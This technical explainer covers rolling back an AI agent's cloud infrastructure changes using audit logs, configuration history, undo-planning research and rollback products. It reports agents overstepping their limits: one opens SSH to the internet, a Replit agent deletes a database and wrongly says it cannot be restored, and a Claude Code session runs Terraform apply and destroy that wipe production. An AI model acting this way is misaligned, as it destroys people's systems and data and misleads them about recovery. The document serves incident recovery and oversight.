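### Finding the agent's calls

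The engineer starts with the audit log. AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, has an SQL query that finds every CloudTrail event for changes to one security group. Adapted to this example, it looks like this:

```
SELECT eventtime, useridentity.arn, eventname,
       requestparameters, responseelements
FROM cloudtrail_logs
WHERE eventname LIKE '%SecurityGroup%'
  AND requestparameters LIKE '%sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f60718%'
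  AND eventtime > '2026-12-01T00:00:00Z'
ORDER BY eventtime ASC;
```

The query returns four entries. Three have the agent's role session, `deploy-agent`, and the earliest of those is from 10:02:10. The fourth is the colleague's call at 11:30. The query doesn't filter by identity, because the engineer also needs to know which changes to keep.

The entries for the removed rules may contain the rules themselves. According to AWS's *revoke-security-group-ingress*, a caller can identify a rule by its ID or by its properties, which must match the existing rule exactly. The agent's requests contain the ports and sources of both deleted rules only if it used properties. The service's response does list each revoked rule in full, including its description, but a team should revoke a test rule to check that its own log records these details.

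An alert about the change is less likely to contain the deleted firewall rule. For example, RuleHound's detection rule *AWS Security Group Ingress Revoked* extracts the time, user account, source IP address and security group. The engineer would still have to find the deleted firewall rule in the log entry or the configuration history.

### Selecting the last record before the first call

The engineer next asks AWS Config for the newest configuration item from before 10:02:10:

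```
aws configservice get-resource-config-history \
  --resource-type AWS::EC2::SecurityGroup \
  --resource-id sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f60718 \
  --later-time 2026-12-01T10:02:10Z \
  --query 'configurationItems[0]'
```

The command-line tool requests further pages automatically, as AWS's *get-resource-config-history* explains, so the command works even if the group hadn't changed for months.

Here the newest item dates from November 12 and contains the three rules from the 10:00 column. The engineer extends the log query back to November 12 to check that nobody changed the group between then and the agent's first call. If someone did, the engineer has to apply that change to the record before using it.

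### Comparing the record with the live group

Compared with the recorded rules (B), the live rules (L) add SSH from anywhere and the payment provider's rule, and are missing SSH from the office and the health-check rule.

A script that made the live group match the record would remove the payment provider's rule along with the agent's, and payments would start failing. A script that deleted every rule and then added the old ones would also block new customers until it finished. If it failed halfway, the website would stay offline.

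The audit log shows which differences are the agent's. Let A be the rules the agent added and R the rules it removed, leaving out any rule that it both added and removed. The wanted set is then

T = (L \ A) ∪ R

The calculation is the same as for Google Cloud's access policies, except that the engineer gets A and R from the agent's calls instead of the log entry. The engineer then checks them against B, which should contain every rule in R and none in A. If it doesn't, the engineer has missed a call or chosen the wrong record.

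A script has to convert address ranges to a standard form before comparing the log with the live rules. If the agent requested `100.68.0.18/18`, AWS stores `100.68.0.0/18`, which is the same range. A script that compared the text directly would not match the agent's request to the rule it created.

The formula can't resolve a conflict over the same access. If another colleague, unable to log in from the office, had added a rule at 11:45 allowing SSH from part of the office's range, the formula would restore the rule for the whole office alongside it. The colleague may have wanted tighter access or may only have needed a quick fix. Neither record contains the reason, so the engineer has to ask the colleague.

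If the agent edited dozens of groups, the engineer can find those that differ from their earlier state more quickly with Cloud Custodian, an open-source tool for managing cloud resources. Cloud Custodian's *aws.security-group* describes a `diff` filter that compares a live group with a previous version from AWS Config, which the engineer can select by date. The engineer still needs the audit log to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's.

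### Applying the difference in a safe order

The result is two rules to add and one to remove:

```
aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress \
  --group-id sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f60718 \
  --ip-permissions '[
    {"IpProtocol":"tcp","FromPort":22,"ToPort":22,
     "IpRanges":[{"CidrIp":"203.0.113.0/24",
                  "Description":"Office SSH"}]},
    {"IpProtocol":"tcp","FromPort":9100,"ToPort":9100,
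     "UserIdGroupPairs":[{"GroupId":"sg-0f9e8d7c6b5a40312"}]}]'

aws ec2 revoke-security-group-ingress \
  --group-id sg-0a1b2c3d4e5f60718 \
  --ip-permissions '[
    {"IpProtocol":"tcp","FromPort":22,"ToPort":22,
     "IpRanges":[{"CidrIp":"0.0.0.0/0"}]}]'
```

Neither command refers to the payment provider's rule, so neither can damage it. The same is true of any rule a colleague adds while the engineer is working.

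The engineer adds the old rules first because people in the office may be using SSH through the agent's open rule. Removing that rule first would cut them off until the second command finished. Adding the old rules first leaves port 22 open for a few more seconds, when it has already been open for two hours. If someone is already attacking the servers, the engineer should close the port first and accept the interruption. The engineer also has to remove a rule first if the group has reached its maximum number of rules.

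Running each command with `--dry-run` first checks that the engineer has permission, but not that the rules exist, and changes nothing. If a command tries to remove a rule that doesn't exist, the result depends on the group's virtual private cloud (VPC), the private network it belongs to. In the default VPC that AWS provides, AWS returns no error and lists the unmatched rule in the output. In any other VPC, the call fails with `InvalidPermission.NotFound` and removes nothing, so one wrong rule in a batch prevents the others from being removed.

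Adding a rule that already exists causes a duplicate rule error. During a reversal, this error may mean that someone else has already restored the rule. The engineer should read the live group again and recalculate the difference.

### Verifying the result

AWS recommends describing the security group afterwards to confirm that the rules are gone. The engineer should compare the live rules with T, because a comparison with the November record would show the payment provider's rule as an error.

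The rules can take a moment to reach the machines, so the team should wait briefly before testing connections. SSH should work from the office and fail from elsewhere, and the health checks should resume. The deployment tool will probably fail again, because it relied on the agent's open rule to connect. The team has to give the tool its own narrow rule.

If the team manages the group with infrastructure as code, someone should also add the payment provider's rule to the code. Otherwise a later deployment may remove it.

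### Why the record is not ready-made input

The engineer had to write the rules in a different format from the one in the record. Here is the office rule in three formats that AWS uses:

| Where | The rule |
|---|---|
| AWS Config's sample record | `{"ipProtocol":"tcp","fromPort":22,"toPort":22,"ipRanges":["203.0.113.0/24"]}` |
| `authorize-security-group-ingress` | `{"IpProtocol":"tcp","FromPort":22,"ToPort":22,"IpRanges":[{"CidrIp":"203.0.113.0/24"}]}` |
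| CloudFormation | `{"IpProtocol":"tcp","FromPort":22,"ToPort":22,"CidrIp":"203.0.113.0/24"}` |

The first format comes from a record that AWS published for a security group in October 2014. The record lists address ranges as plain text, with no place for a description, so a restored rule would lose any note about its purpose. Newer records may contain more, so a team should look at one of its own before writing a conversion script.

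When creating a replacement, the engineer also has to leave out the values that only AWS can set. In the sample record, these include the group's ID and the account that owns it.

Other values can be set only at creation. For a security group, these are the name, description and VPC, according to AWS. If an engineer restores a group through CloudFormation and the description differs from the original by even one word, CloudFormation replaces the whole group. For an inbound rule defined as its own CloudFormation resource, AWS Fundamentals' *EC2 SecurityGroupIngress* marks every property except the description as create-only, so changing a port means deleting the rule and creating another.

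When CloudFormation modifies a rule within a group, it removes the old version before adding the new one. AWS warns that this briefly drops traffic. An engineer can avoid this by using the separate commands above to add the new rule before removing the old one.

Security group rules contain no secrets, but many other resources do. AWS doesn't return a database's administrator password to AWS Config, so the history doesn't contain it. Lambda functions often have passwords in their environment variables. In 2024 a user asked AWS to add these variables to its published schema for AWS Config, and Ecosyste.ms' *awslabs/aws-config-resource-schema issues and pull requests* lists the request as open. The schema covers only the properties that customers can search, so a recorded item might still include the variables. Another user reported that the property for when an IAM role was last used had always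 been `null`, so a property can be in the schema but have no recorded value.

### CloudFormation's schema and Cloud Control API

Writing a recorded configuration back would be easier if AWS Config stored resources in a format that AWS also accepted as input. CloudFormation has such a format, defined by a schema for each resource type. Cloud Control API, which creates and changes many kinds of AWS resources through the same few operations, uses those schemas too.

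AWS Config's older resource types don't follow CloudFormation's property names. The security group record has a list called `ipPermissions`, where CloudFormation has `SecurityGroupIngress`. For virtual machines, AWS's schema files for AWS Config use `configuration.imageId`, where CloudFormation has `ImageId`. Ecosyste.ms' *AWS Config Resource Schema* reproduces part of those files. Yet AWS's list of supported types refers readers to the CloudFormation reference for the properties of every type, including these two.

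Types that AWS added later seem to follow CloudFormation's names more closely, including the repositories in ECR, its storage service for container images. AWS Config also has a setting called `CFN_RESOURCE_SCHEMA`, but AWS's *resourceConfigurationSchemaType* describes it as the schema for resource details that a customer submits, which says nothing about the format of the recorded history. The reliable test is to compare a recorded item with the schema, which this command returns:

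```
aws cloudformation describe-type \
  --type-name AWS::EC2::SecurityGroup --type RESOURCE
```

The schema also lists read-only, create-only and write-only properties. AWS accepts a write-only property, such as a database password, but never returns it. So a team can check in advance which values the history is certain to lack and store them elsewhere.

The same output has a `ProvisioningType` field, which shows what Cloud Control API can do with a resource type. It can create and update a `FULLY_MUTABLE` type, create and delete but not update an `IMMUTABLE` type, and can't manage a `NON_PROVISIONABLE` type. It can write security groups. Pulumi, an infrastructure-as-code tool, offers them in its `aws-native` package, which is built on Cloud Control API.

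To update a resource, the engineer sends a list of edits in JSON Patch, a standard format. This constructed patch removes the agent's rule:

```
[
  {"op": "test", "path": "/SecurityGroupIngress/1",
   "value": {"IpProtocol": "tcp", "FromPort": 22,
             "ToPort": 22, "CidrIp": "0.0.0.0/0"}},
  {"op": "remove", "path": "/SecurityGroupIngress/1"}
]
```

The patch identifies the rule by its position in the list, counting from zero, so the engineer first has to read the live group through the same API. If a colleague's edit has since moved a different rule into that position, the `test` operation fails and, according to AWS, Cloud Control API makes no changes. Without the test, the patch would delete the wrong rule.

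This protection ends once the update begins. If the update fails partway, Cloud Control API doesn't roll the resource back, so the engineer has to compare the live group with T again. AWS also strongly advises against using the API on resources that another service manages, such as those in a CloudFormation stack. The engineer should restore those through the stack's template.

### If the agent had deleted the group

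In a variation on this example, the agent deletes `web` altogether. AWS doesn't allow a group to be deleted while a machine uses it or another group in the same VPC refers to it, so the agent first moves the two web servers to a new group and removes a rule in the database's group that allowed connections from `web`.

The last configuration item before the deletion may already show a group with no machines, so the engineer should use the last item before the agent's first preparatory call. To find that call, the engineer searches the audit log for everything the agent did that morning. A search for security group events alone could miss the calls that moved the machines, because AWS logs those as changes to machines or network interfaces.

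The engineer can then create the replacement in this order:

1. Create a group with the recorded name, description and VPC, which must be right the first time.
2. Correct the outbound rules. AWS gives a new group rules that allow all outbound traffic, so a group that used to restrict it would otherwise come back less secure.
3. Add the inbound rules.
4. Change every reference from the old ID to the new one.
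5. Attach the group to the machines.

CloudFormation adds default outbound rules to a security group unless the template contains at least one outbound rule. An empty list therefore can't restore a group that had no outbound rules. AWS's workaround is a single rule that allows outbound traffic only to `127.0.0.1/32`, the address a machine uses for itself.

The replacement always has a new ID, because AWS assigns IDs and engineers can't choose them. Anything that still refers to the old ID won't work with the replacement. If the engineer forgets to update the rule in the database's group, the web servers will start normally but won't be able to reach the database.

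| Reference to the old ID | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Machines and network interfaces | Relationships in the old group's configuration item |
| Rules in the group that refer to the group itself | The recorded rules |
| Rules in other groups that the agent removed | The agent's revoke calls, or earlier items for those groups |
| Rules in other VPCs | A search of the live groups there |
| Launch templates, scripts and infrastructure as code | A text search for the old ID |

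The engineer can use the recorded relationships to identify which virtual machines to reattach. AWS's sample item lists four that used the group. The call to reattach a machine replaces its whole list of groups, so the engineer has to send the complete list, including any groups a colleague has added since.

The relationships are little help in finding the other references. According to AWS, a security group's item can list machines, network interfaces and the VPC. That list doesn't include other groups whose rules refer to it, and AWS Config records no relationships for launch templates, the saved settings for starting new machines. A forgotten launch template may cause no trouble until the company next adds a server, perhaps weeks later.

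AWS's sample group also refers to itself in three of its six inbound rules, which let its machines communicate with each other. If copied unchanged, those rules would refer to a group that no longer exists, so an engineer has to create the new group first and then add the rules with its ID.

If two deleted groups refer to each other, the engineer creates both without those rules and then adds the rules. CloudFormation rejects two groups that refer to each other in their embedded rules, because each would have to exist before the other, so AWS tells customers to define such rules as separate resources. An engineer can work out the order by hand for a few groups, and software can compute it for many dependent resources, as the NICTA undo system does.

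Infrastructure as code reduces this work if the code refers to the group by its name in the template. CloudFormation's `Fn::GetAtt` function looks up the group's current ID, so resources in the same stack get the new one when the stack is updated with the replacement. An ID typed directly into the template has to be changed by hand.

### Reversing changes automatically

Two hours passed before the engineer noticed the open port. A program can respond much sooner, and AWS has published two kinds.

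AWS's *How to Automatically Revert and Receive Notifications About Changes* describes a Lambda function that removes any inbound rule added to a monitored security group. CloudTrail logs the addition as an `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` call, which triggers the function. The function also emails the team the change and the name of the person who made it. In AWS's demonstration, the group allows only web traffic, and the function removes a newly added SSH rule after a few moments.

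*Event-Driven AWS Security* (Rich, 2016), a post on the blog of the security research firm Securosis, includes a similar function of about 100 lines. In limited testing, the function reversed changes within 10 seconds. By default it reverses every added inbound rule in the account, but its conditions can limit this to particular callers, groups or networks. If the agent has its own identity, a team could set the function to reverse only the agent's changes.

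A reader of Rich's post asked how the trigger would identify unwanted changes. Rich suggested an approval system that saves a token in a separate AWS account. The function would check for this token before reversing a change. A person could then approve an agent's firewall change in advance without turning off automatic reversal.

AWS Config's remediation instead relies on Config rules, which check whether resources meet a requirement, such as no SSH access from the whole internet. If a group fails the check, AWS Config can run a runbook, a predefined series of steps, to correct it. One such runbook, `AWSConfigRemediation-RemoveUnrestrictedSourceIngressRules`, removes every inbound rule that allows traffic from all addresses (AWS, 2026).

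Barking Iguana's *Lab*, a tutorial, connects this runbook to a rule that checks only for open SSH. It warns that the runbook removes more access than the rule flags. In the online shop, the rule would correctly flag the agent's change on port 22, but the runbook would also remove customers' access on port 443 and take the website offline.

The table shows the shop's rules after each method has run. It assumes that the reverter monitors changes by everyone.

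| Inbound rule | Event reverter | Remediation runbook | Step-by-step restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port 443 from anywhere | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| SSH from the office | Still missing | Still missing | Restored |
| Health checks | Still missing | Still missing | Restored |
| SSH from anywhere | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Payment provider | Removed | Kept | Kept |

Neither automatic method looks up the earlier configuration. The reverter assumes that the group was correct before each new rule, and it ignores deletions. The runbook enforces a requirement that the original group never met, because its port 443 was always open to everyone.

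Remediation can also lag behind the violation because, according to Barking Iguana, AWS Config works from periodic compliance snapshots. By default, AWS Config stops trying to fix a group after five failed attempts within 60 seconds, and it sends no alert. Re-running the rule doesn't reliably check the result, because the rule evaluates the last recorded configuration. The tutorial's test script reads the live group instead.

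The two methods can interfere with each other. If the reverter removes the agent's rule first, the runbook's call to remove it may fail because the rule no longer exists. A question on AWS re:Post describes a remediation that failed with this error, `InvalidPermission.NotFound`.

A team could write its own function that automatically restores deleted rules, taking their details from the event or from AWS Config. It would need permission to create rules, which neither published method has. Rich's function and AWS's runbook can view and revoke rules, so a malfunction could block traffic but couldn't open a port to attackers. A function that restores rules could do both, so it makes sense to let a program close ports within seconds and have an engineer approve the rules to add back.

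## Checkpoints and automated planning: the NICTA undo system

In the firewall example, an engineer worked out by hand which calls to make and in what order. In 2012, researchers at National ICT Australia (NICTA) presented a system that does this automatically. It saves the state of a customer's AWS resources before work begins. If the work goes wrong, a planning program searches for a series of API calls that would restore the saved state.

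The researchers designed the system for human administrators and their scripts. The "AI planning" in the papers' titles is an older branch of AI that doesn't involve language models. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions using a formal description of what each action does.

Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) described the first version in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*. They had run into the problem while developing a product for Yuruware, when failed tests left their AWS resources in arbitrary states. *Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) added a way to check in advance whether an operation can be undone.

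### Why reversing each call in turn can fail

According to Weber and colleagues, you can't undo a series of AWS calls by making the opposite of each one, starting with the newest, an approach software engineers call a saga. For example, when someone creates an autoscaling rule, AWS may start extra virtual machines. If an administrator shuts those machines down, AWS will replace them because the rule is still in force.

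A constructed example shows another problem. A company has a running virtual machine of size `t2.large`, with a data disk and a fixed public address, which AWS calls an Elastic IP address. An agent makes five calls:

1. Stop the machine.
2. Change its size to `t2.micro`.
3. Detach the disk.
4. Delete the disk.
5. Start the machine.

In the version of EC2 the researchers modelled, a stopped machine has no Elastic IP address, so the first call also disconnects the address.

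If the disk can be recovered, making the opposite calls in reverse order would stop the machine, recover the disk, attach it, restore the old size and start the machine. The machine would still have no address, because the agent never made a separate call to disconnect the address.

### How the planner finds the order

The NICTA system describes each API operation by its preconditions, which must be true before the call, and its effects. It writes these descriptions in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Simplified, the operations for this example look like this:

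| Operation | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recover disk | Disk marked as deleted | Disk available |
| Attach disk | Disk available | Disk attached to the machine |
| Stop machine | Machine running | Machine stopped, address disconnected |
| Change size | Machine stopped | Machine has the new size |
| Start machine | Machine stopped | Machine running |
| Connect address | Machine running, address free | Address connected |

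The planner also needs a starting state and a goal. The starting state is the current one, in which the machine is small and running, with no disk or address. The goal is the checkpoint, the state saved before the agent began. One plan that reaches it is:

1. Recover the disk.
2. Stop the machine.
3. Change its size to `t2.large`.
4. Attach the disk.
5. Start the machine.
6. Connect the address.

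The preconditions determine most of this order. The planner can't change the size until the machine has stopped, and it can't connect the address until the machine is running again. It can attach the disk at any point after recovering it. The planner includes the sixth call because the machine had an address at the checkpoint, even though the call isn't the opposite of anything the agent did.

The model allows for failed calls. In its description of disk deletion, the operation either deletes the disk or ends in an unrecoverable failure. If a step in a plan fails but the system can still return to the checkpoint, it switches to a backup plan.

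Someone has to keep the model up to date. Machines in today's VPCs keep their Elastic IP address when they stop, so a planner using the old description would add an unnecessary call. A more serious error in the model could produce a plan that fails halfway.

### Postponing deletions

No API call brings back a deleted disk, so the system prevents the deletion. Data61 (2014), the research organization that NICTA became part of, released the system as an extension to AWS's command-line tools with four new commands:

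- `aws-checkpoint` saves the current state.
- `aws-rollback` returns to the checkpoint.
- `aws-commit` accepts the changes.
- `aws-undelete` recovers a resource before the commit.

Once a checkpoint exists, a delete command only marks the resource as deleted, which the researchers call a pseudo-delete. The disk in the example therefore keeps its data. The system actually deletes the resource when the user runs `aws-commit`, and AWS charges for it until then.

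The protection covers only commands that go through the tool. An agent that called AWS's API from a Python program to delete the disk would delete it immediately. A team using this method with an agent would have to remove the agent's permission to delete resources and have a separate program, with its own identity, carry out deletions after approval.

A checkpoint also doesn't capture a resource's internal state. If the agent overwrote a database on the disk, the rollback would reattach the disk with the overwritten database. The researchers listed capturing internal state as future work in both 2012 and 2013.

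### Checking in advance whether an operation can be undone

Before an administrator makes a call, the system can check whether there would be a way back. Wada and Weber (2016), in *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System*, a patent on the method, give the definition. Let s be a state in which operation a can run, and let s′ be any state that a might produce from s. Then

a is undoable in s if, for every such s′, a plan leads from s′ back to s.

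The operation is generally undoable if this holds for every state s in which it can run.

If an undo had to restore every property, almost nothing on AWS would pass. For example, restarting a virtual machine changes its start time, and no API call can restore the old one. The administrator therefore lists the properties that matter, and the checker ignores the others. Data61 found that most things can be undone if the user disregards properties such as public DNS names, internal IP addresses and start times. Disregarding them is acceptable for most web servers, but not if another program connects to the machine by its internal address.

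The check can run offline or online. An offline check covers every operation in every situation, including situations that may never occur. An online check covers only the next operation in the resources' current state, but it has to read that state first, which slows the work down. The online check seems more useful for an agent, because a program could run it before each call and ask a person to approve anything irreversible.

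In 2013, Weber and colleagues described a positive result from their checker as a "formal guarantee" that any sequence of the checked operations can be undone. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, a 2016 paper by Daum, Torralba and colleagues, including Weber, re-examined the method and weakened that claim. To save time, the original checker varies only the facts that seem relevant to an operation and sets all others to false, so it can miss a state in which the undo fails and wrongly report that the operation is undoable.

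On the AWS model, the checker made no errors of this kind. It made the opposite error when the model left out some conditions, such as the fact that a stopped machine has no address. The check then included states that can't occur, and it reported that starting a machine couldn't be undone. With those conditions added, the checker classified every operation correctly. The newer method was correct with or without them, but took about 15 seconds instead of 3.

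Creating an autoscaling group was the only operation that failed the check. Daum and colleagues found that it still meets a weaker standard, which requires that everything true before the operation can be made true again but allows something extra to remain. An engineer would often accept that result if the leftover is harmless.

### What the evaluation found

The researchers modelled 35 AWS operations on seven resource types: virtual machines, disks, disk snapshots, Elastic IP addresses, security groups, autoscaling groups and tags. For security groups, the model covered only creating and deleting a group, so the undo system couldn't have planned how to restore the online shop's firewall rules.

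| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Planning situations tested in 2012 | About 70 |
| Longest plan needed in practical use | 20 steps |
| Time to carry out a 10-step plan | About 145 seconds |
| Offline check of all 35 operations | 1,330 planning problems in 11.0 seconds |

In the 2012 tests, the planner found a plan in less than 2.5 seconds, even when the plan was several times longer than the practical maximum. Carrying out a plan took much longer, at about 14.5 seconds per step. At that rate, a 20-step plan would take almost five minutes, during which customers might have no service.

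The researchers also examined some of their own routine tasks, such as adding a replica to a database server, enlarging a disk and upgrading an application, and confirmed that these could be undone once the checker ignored certain properties. This is weaker evidence than real incidents would provide, because the researchers chose the tasks and knew the system well. The slides from both talks give planning times, but not the number of rollbacks that failed on live resources.

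The released tool was more limited than the model. It supported virtual machines, disks and Elastic IP addresses, with only partial support for other types, and Data61 warned that it might still contain bugs.

Satyal, Weber and colleagues (2015) reported that planning time in the earlier system eventually grows exponentially as rollbacks get larger. They avoided this growth in their experiments by dividing each rollback into parts that could be planned in parallel. Reversing an agent's changes to hundreds of resources would require such a method.

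### Configuration history in place of a checkpoint

A configuration history might supply the goal the planner needs when nobody took a checkpoint. The model describes a resource by its status, its relationships to other resources, and its attributes, such as size. An AWS configuration item for a virtual machine contains all three.

To build the goal, a program would take each resource's last item from before the agent's first call and translate it into PDDL. On Google Cloud, an export of the whole project at that time would serve the same purpose with less work. Azure's change records would be enough for resources the agent only updated, but they don't contain the settings of deleted resources.

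A gap in the recorded history would mislead the planner. Wada and Weber allow a goal to leave some facts open, and the planner then accepts any value for them. The table shows what could happen in the example if one fact were missing from the history, assuming the company still uses pseudo-deletes.

| Missing from the history | Planner's calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All six | The before-state |
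| The machine's size | Recover and attach the disk, connect the address | The machine stays small |
| The address's connection | The first five | Nobody can reach the machine at its old address |
| The disk | Stop, resize and start the machine, connect the address | The disk is still marked as deleted, and the next commit erases it |

In all four cases the planner reports success, because it has reached the goal it was given.

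Treating missing facts as false would be worse. AWS Config doesn't support DNS records. If someone extended the planner to cover them and it treated records missing from the history as nonexistent, its plan would delete every DNS record the company has. A safer program would list the resource types and properties missing from the history and exclude them from the plan until a person supplied the values.

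Without pseudo-deletes, even a complete history isn't enough. The agent's fourth call would have destroyed the disk, and the planner would have no operation for recovering it. It could create an empty disk of the same size, but the new disk would have a different ID, so the planner couldn't achieve the original goal. If the company had a snapshot of the disk, the planner could create the new disk from that, but someone would first have to change the goal from "this disk is attached" to "a disk with this data is attached".

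A history does have two advantages over a checkpoint. It exists even if nobody expected trouble, and it is still there if someone finds a mistake weeks after the commit. It can also help a team keep colleagues' changes. Data61's rollback command reverts everything since the checkpoint, so in the firewall example a similar rollback would have removed the payment provider's rule. But the planner can work toward any goal, so a team could define one that keeps the live state and reverses only the agent's changes, then request a plan to reach it.

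For planned work, a deliberate checkpoint is still the better source. A simple one for this example takes three commands:

```
aws ec2 describe-instances > instances.json
aws ec2 describe-volumes   > volumes.json
aws ec2 describe-addresses > addresses.json
```

These read the resources directly, so they don't depend on whether AWS Config recorded the latest change. The team should run them just before the agent starts, take a snapshot of any disk whose data matters, and store the files where the agent can't change them.

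### Rollback for AI agents

Recent proposals for AI agents use the same ideas. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a control layer that checks an agent's work at seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result. At these points, the layer can pause the agent and change or roll back its action, among other interventions.

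A rollback in this architecture returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each change the agent has made since. The checkpoint mainly records the agent's own execution, so it can't replace a record of the cloud resources, which the compensating actions have to restore.

Tallam bases this on sagas, which the NICTA researchers had rejected for AWS. The two positions are compatible if someone writes the compensating actions carefully. In the example, the action that compensates for stopping the machine would have to restart it and reconnect the address. The NICTA researchers considered it tedious to write such code for every case, and a planner avoids that by working from the model. But compensating actions can deal with effects outside the cloud provider's API, for example by refunding a payment.

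Some effects, such as a sent email, have no compensating action. In this architecture, people sort actions in advance into those that can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and the agent needs explicit permission for the last group. The NICTA check is similar, but a planner decides the category.

Tallam tested the part of the system that makes policy decisions, but not rollback of a live system, and acknowledges that rollback is where current software falls furthest short of the design. If several agents work at once, one agent's rollback may interfere with another's changes. Tallam adopts a standard method for detecting such conflicts but doesn't work out the details.

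A checkpoint can be much simpler. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (March 2026), Avinash Rajeev of the consulting firm PwC recommends giving critical tasks to ordinary scripts, which can write an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation. For the resize, the file would need only the machine's ID and `t2.large`.

The same article describes how, in July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but Replit's checkpoints allowed it to be. Engineers should therefore check the available records before accepting an agent's statement that a change is permanent.

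### Rubrik Agent Rewind

Rubrik, a data backup and security company, sells Agent Rewind, a product for reversing agents' changes, which it announced in August 2025 in *When AI Agents Go Awry*. The company told Virtualization & Cloud Review that the product records every action an agent takes (*Rubrik Hits Undo on AI Agent Mistakes*, 2025). Agent Rewind restores earlier states from snapshots and, according to IT Brew, covers files, databases, configurations and code repositories.

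Snapshots would include the data that configuration history leaves out. Rubrik also says that a rollback undoes "only an agent's specific modifications without affecting other changes". That would preserve colleagues' work, but there appears to be no published independent test of the claim.

Devvret Rishi, who manages Rubrik's AI business, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions in systems outside a company's control are harder to undo. Cal Al-Dhubaib, also of Rubrik, said in an interview with ICE, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, that Rubrik's product depends on customers having already inventoried their data. Al-Dhubaib also described a small business that lost its order records and had to reconstruct them by matching payment records with invoices.

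A press release carried by the news agency AAP in June 2026 reported on a study which found that only 30% of organizations have robust, tested ways to roll back agents' harmful actions. Rubrik presented the study at its own conference and sells a product for rolling back such actions, which is a reason for some caution about the figure.

A company considering Agent Rewind could test its main claim with the firewall example. An agent removes two rules and adds one, a colleague adds another, and the company then uses Agent Rewind to reverse the agent's work. The colleague's rule should remain. A second test, in which the agent deletes the whole group, would show whether Agent Rewind also updates references to the old group's ID.

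## The DataTalks.Club deletion: rebuilding from code, history and backups

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted the network, servers and database behind Alexey Grigorev's online course platform. The platform was working again about 24 hours later. Grigorev rebuilt the network and servers from code, but the code didn't contain the students' work, which survived only because AWS still had a database copy that Grigorev couldn't see.

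Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in subjects such as data engineering and machine learning. Its platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* gives a timeline of the incident, and Rootly's later interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds details.

### How Terraform uses its state file

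Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform. In this infrastructure-as-code tool, an engineer declares the wanted resources in text files. This constructed example declares a database:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
  engine            = "postgres"
  instance_class    = "db.t4g.medium"
  allocated_storage = 50
}
```

The declaration doesn't show whether the database already exists. Terraform keeps that information in a separate state file. This file records the resources that Terraform manages, with their IDs and other attributes as found in the cloud (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*).

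The command `terraform plan` lists the changes that would make the cloud match the code, and `terraform apply` carries them out. Let D be the set of resources declared in the code and S the set listed in the state file. Then

`apply` creates D \ S
`apply` deletes S \ D
`destroy` deletes S

Terraform updates a resource that is in both the code and the state file if its settings differ from the code. If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record of existing resources, so `apply` tries to create everything in the code again. If someone swaps in a different state file, `destroy` deletes the resources listed in that file instead.

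### From a missing state file to a deleted database

On the evening of February 26, Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent advised him to create a separate Terraform project for it. Grigorev added the site to the existing project instead so that the two sites could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When the agent ran `terraform plan`, the plan listed about 100 resources to create, although he expected five or six. Users can make Claude Code ask for permission before certain actions, as Nolan (2026) notes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, but Grigorev was running it in a mode that skips those checks. While he was thinking about the number, the agent was already running `apply`. He stopped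 it, but Terraform had already created duplicates of some production resources.

Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool, show him the list, and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the production state file, to the new computer as an archive. He told the agent about the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. He didn't notice when the agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, replacing the new state file with the production one.

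Some duplicates were hard to delete one by one, so the agent proposed running `terraform destroy`. Grigorev thought this would remove only what Terraform had just created, and he let the command run.

| Moment | Resources in the state file | Effect of the command |
|---|---|---|
| First run on the new computer | None | `apply` starts creating about 100 resources |
| After Grigorev stops `apply` | The duplicates created so far | `destroy` would delete the duplicates |
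| After the agent unpacks the archive | Production | `destroy` deletes production |

At about 11 PM Grigorev found that the course platform was down. It had lost its database, private network and load balancers, along with the ECS cluster that ran the application's containers and the bastion host, the machine administrators used to reach the private network.

Cleaning up from the audit log would have been safer. A CloudTrail search for creation calls since 10 PM would have listed the duplicates, usually with their IDs. Production resources created in earlier months would not have appeared, whichever state file was in the folder.

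### What came back, and from what

Grigorev expected a short interruption, because AWS made a snapshot of the database every night at 2 AM. But the AWS console showed no snapshots. The event log for RDS, the database service, still listed the 2 AM backup, though clicking the entry opened nothing. AWS support confirmed that the deletion request had covered the database and all its snapshots.

Grigorev had to upgrade his support plan to get a quick answer, adding about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot on AWS's side that he couldn't see. AWS didn't make it available again until the following night.

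| What the agent deleted | How Grigorev recovered it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Network, container cluster, bastion host | Terraform code | While waiting for AWS |
| Load balancers | Terraform code, with several merged into one | While waiting for AWS |
| Database server | Terraform code | Empty while waiting; final version after AWS restored the snapshot |
| Database contents | Snapshot that only AWS could reach | About 24 hours after the deletion |

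Grigorev describes the Terraform work as relatively quick. He also simplified the infrastructure as he rebuilt it, so the result wasn't an exact copy of the original. He used Terraform to create the final database server from the restored snapshot.

He then found 1,943,200 rows in the table `courses_answer`. The restored database clearly held a lot of real work, but Grigorev gives no row count from before the deletion, so some data could still have been missing. If AWS restored the 2 AM snapshot, it was about 21 hours old when the agent deleted the database, and any homework submitted in between would be missing. Grigorev doesn't mention any such loss. A team can make this check stronger by saving row counts and the time of the newest row before an agent starts work.

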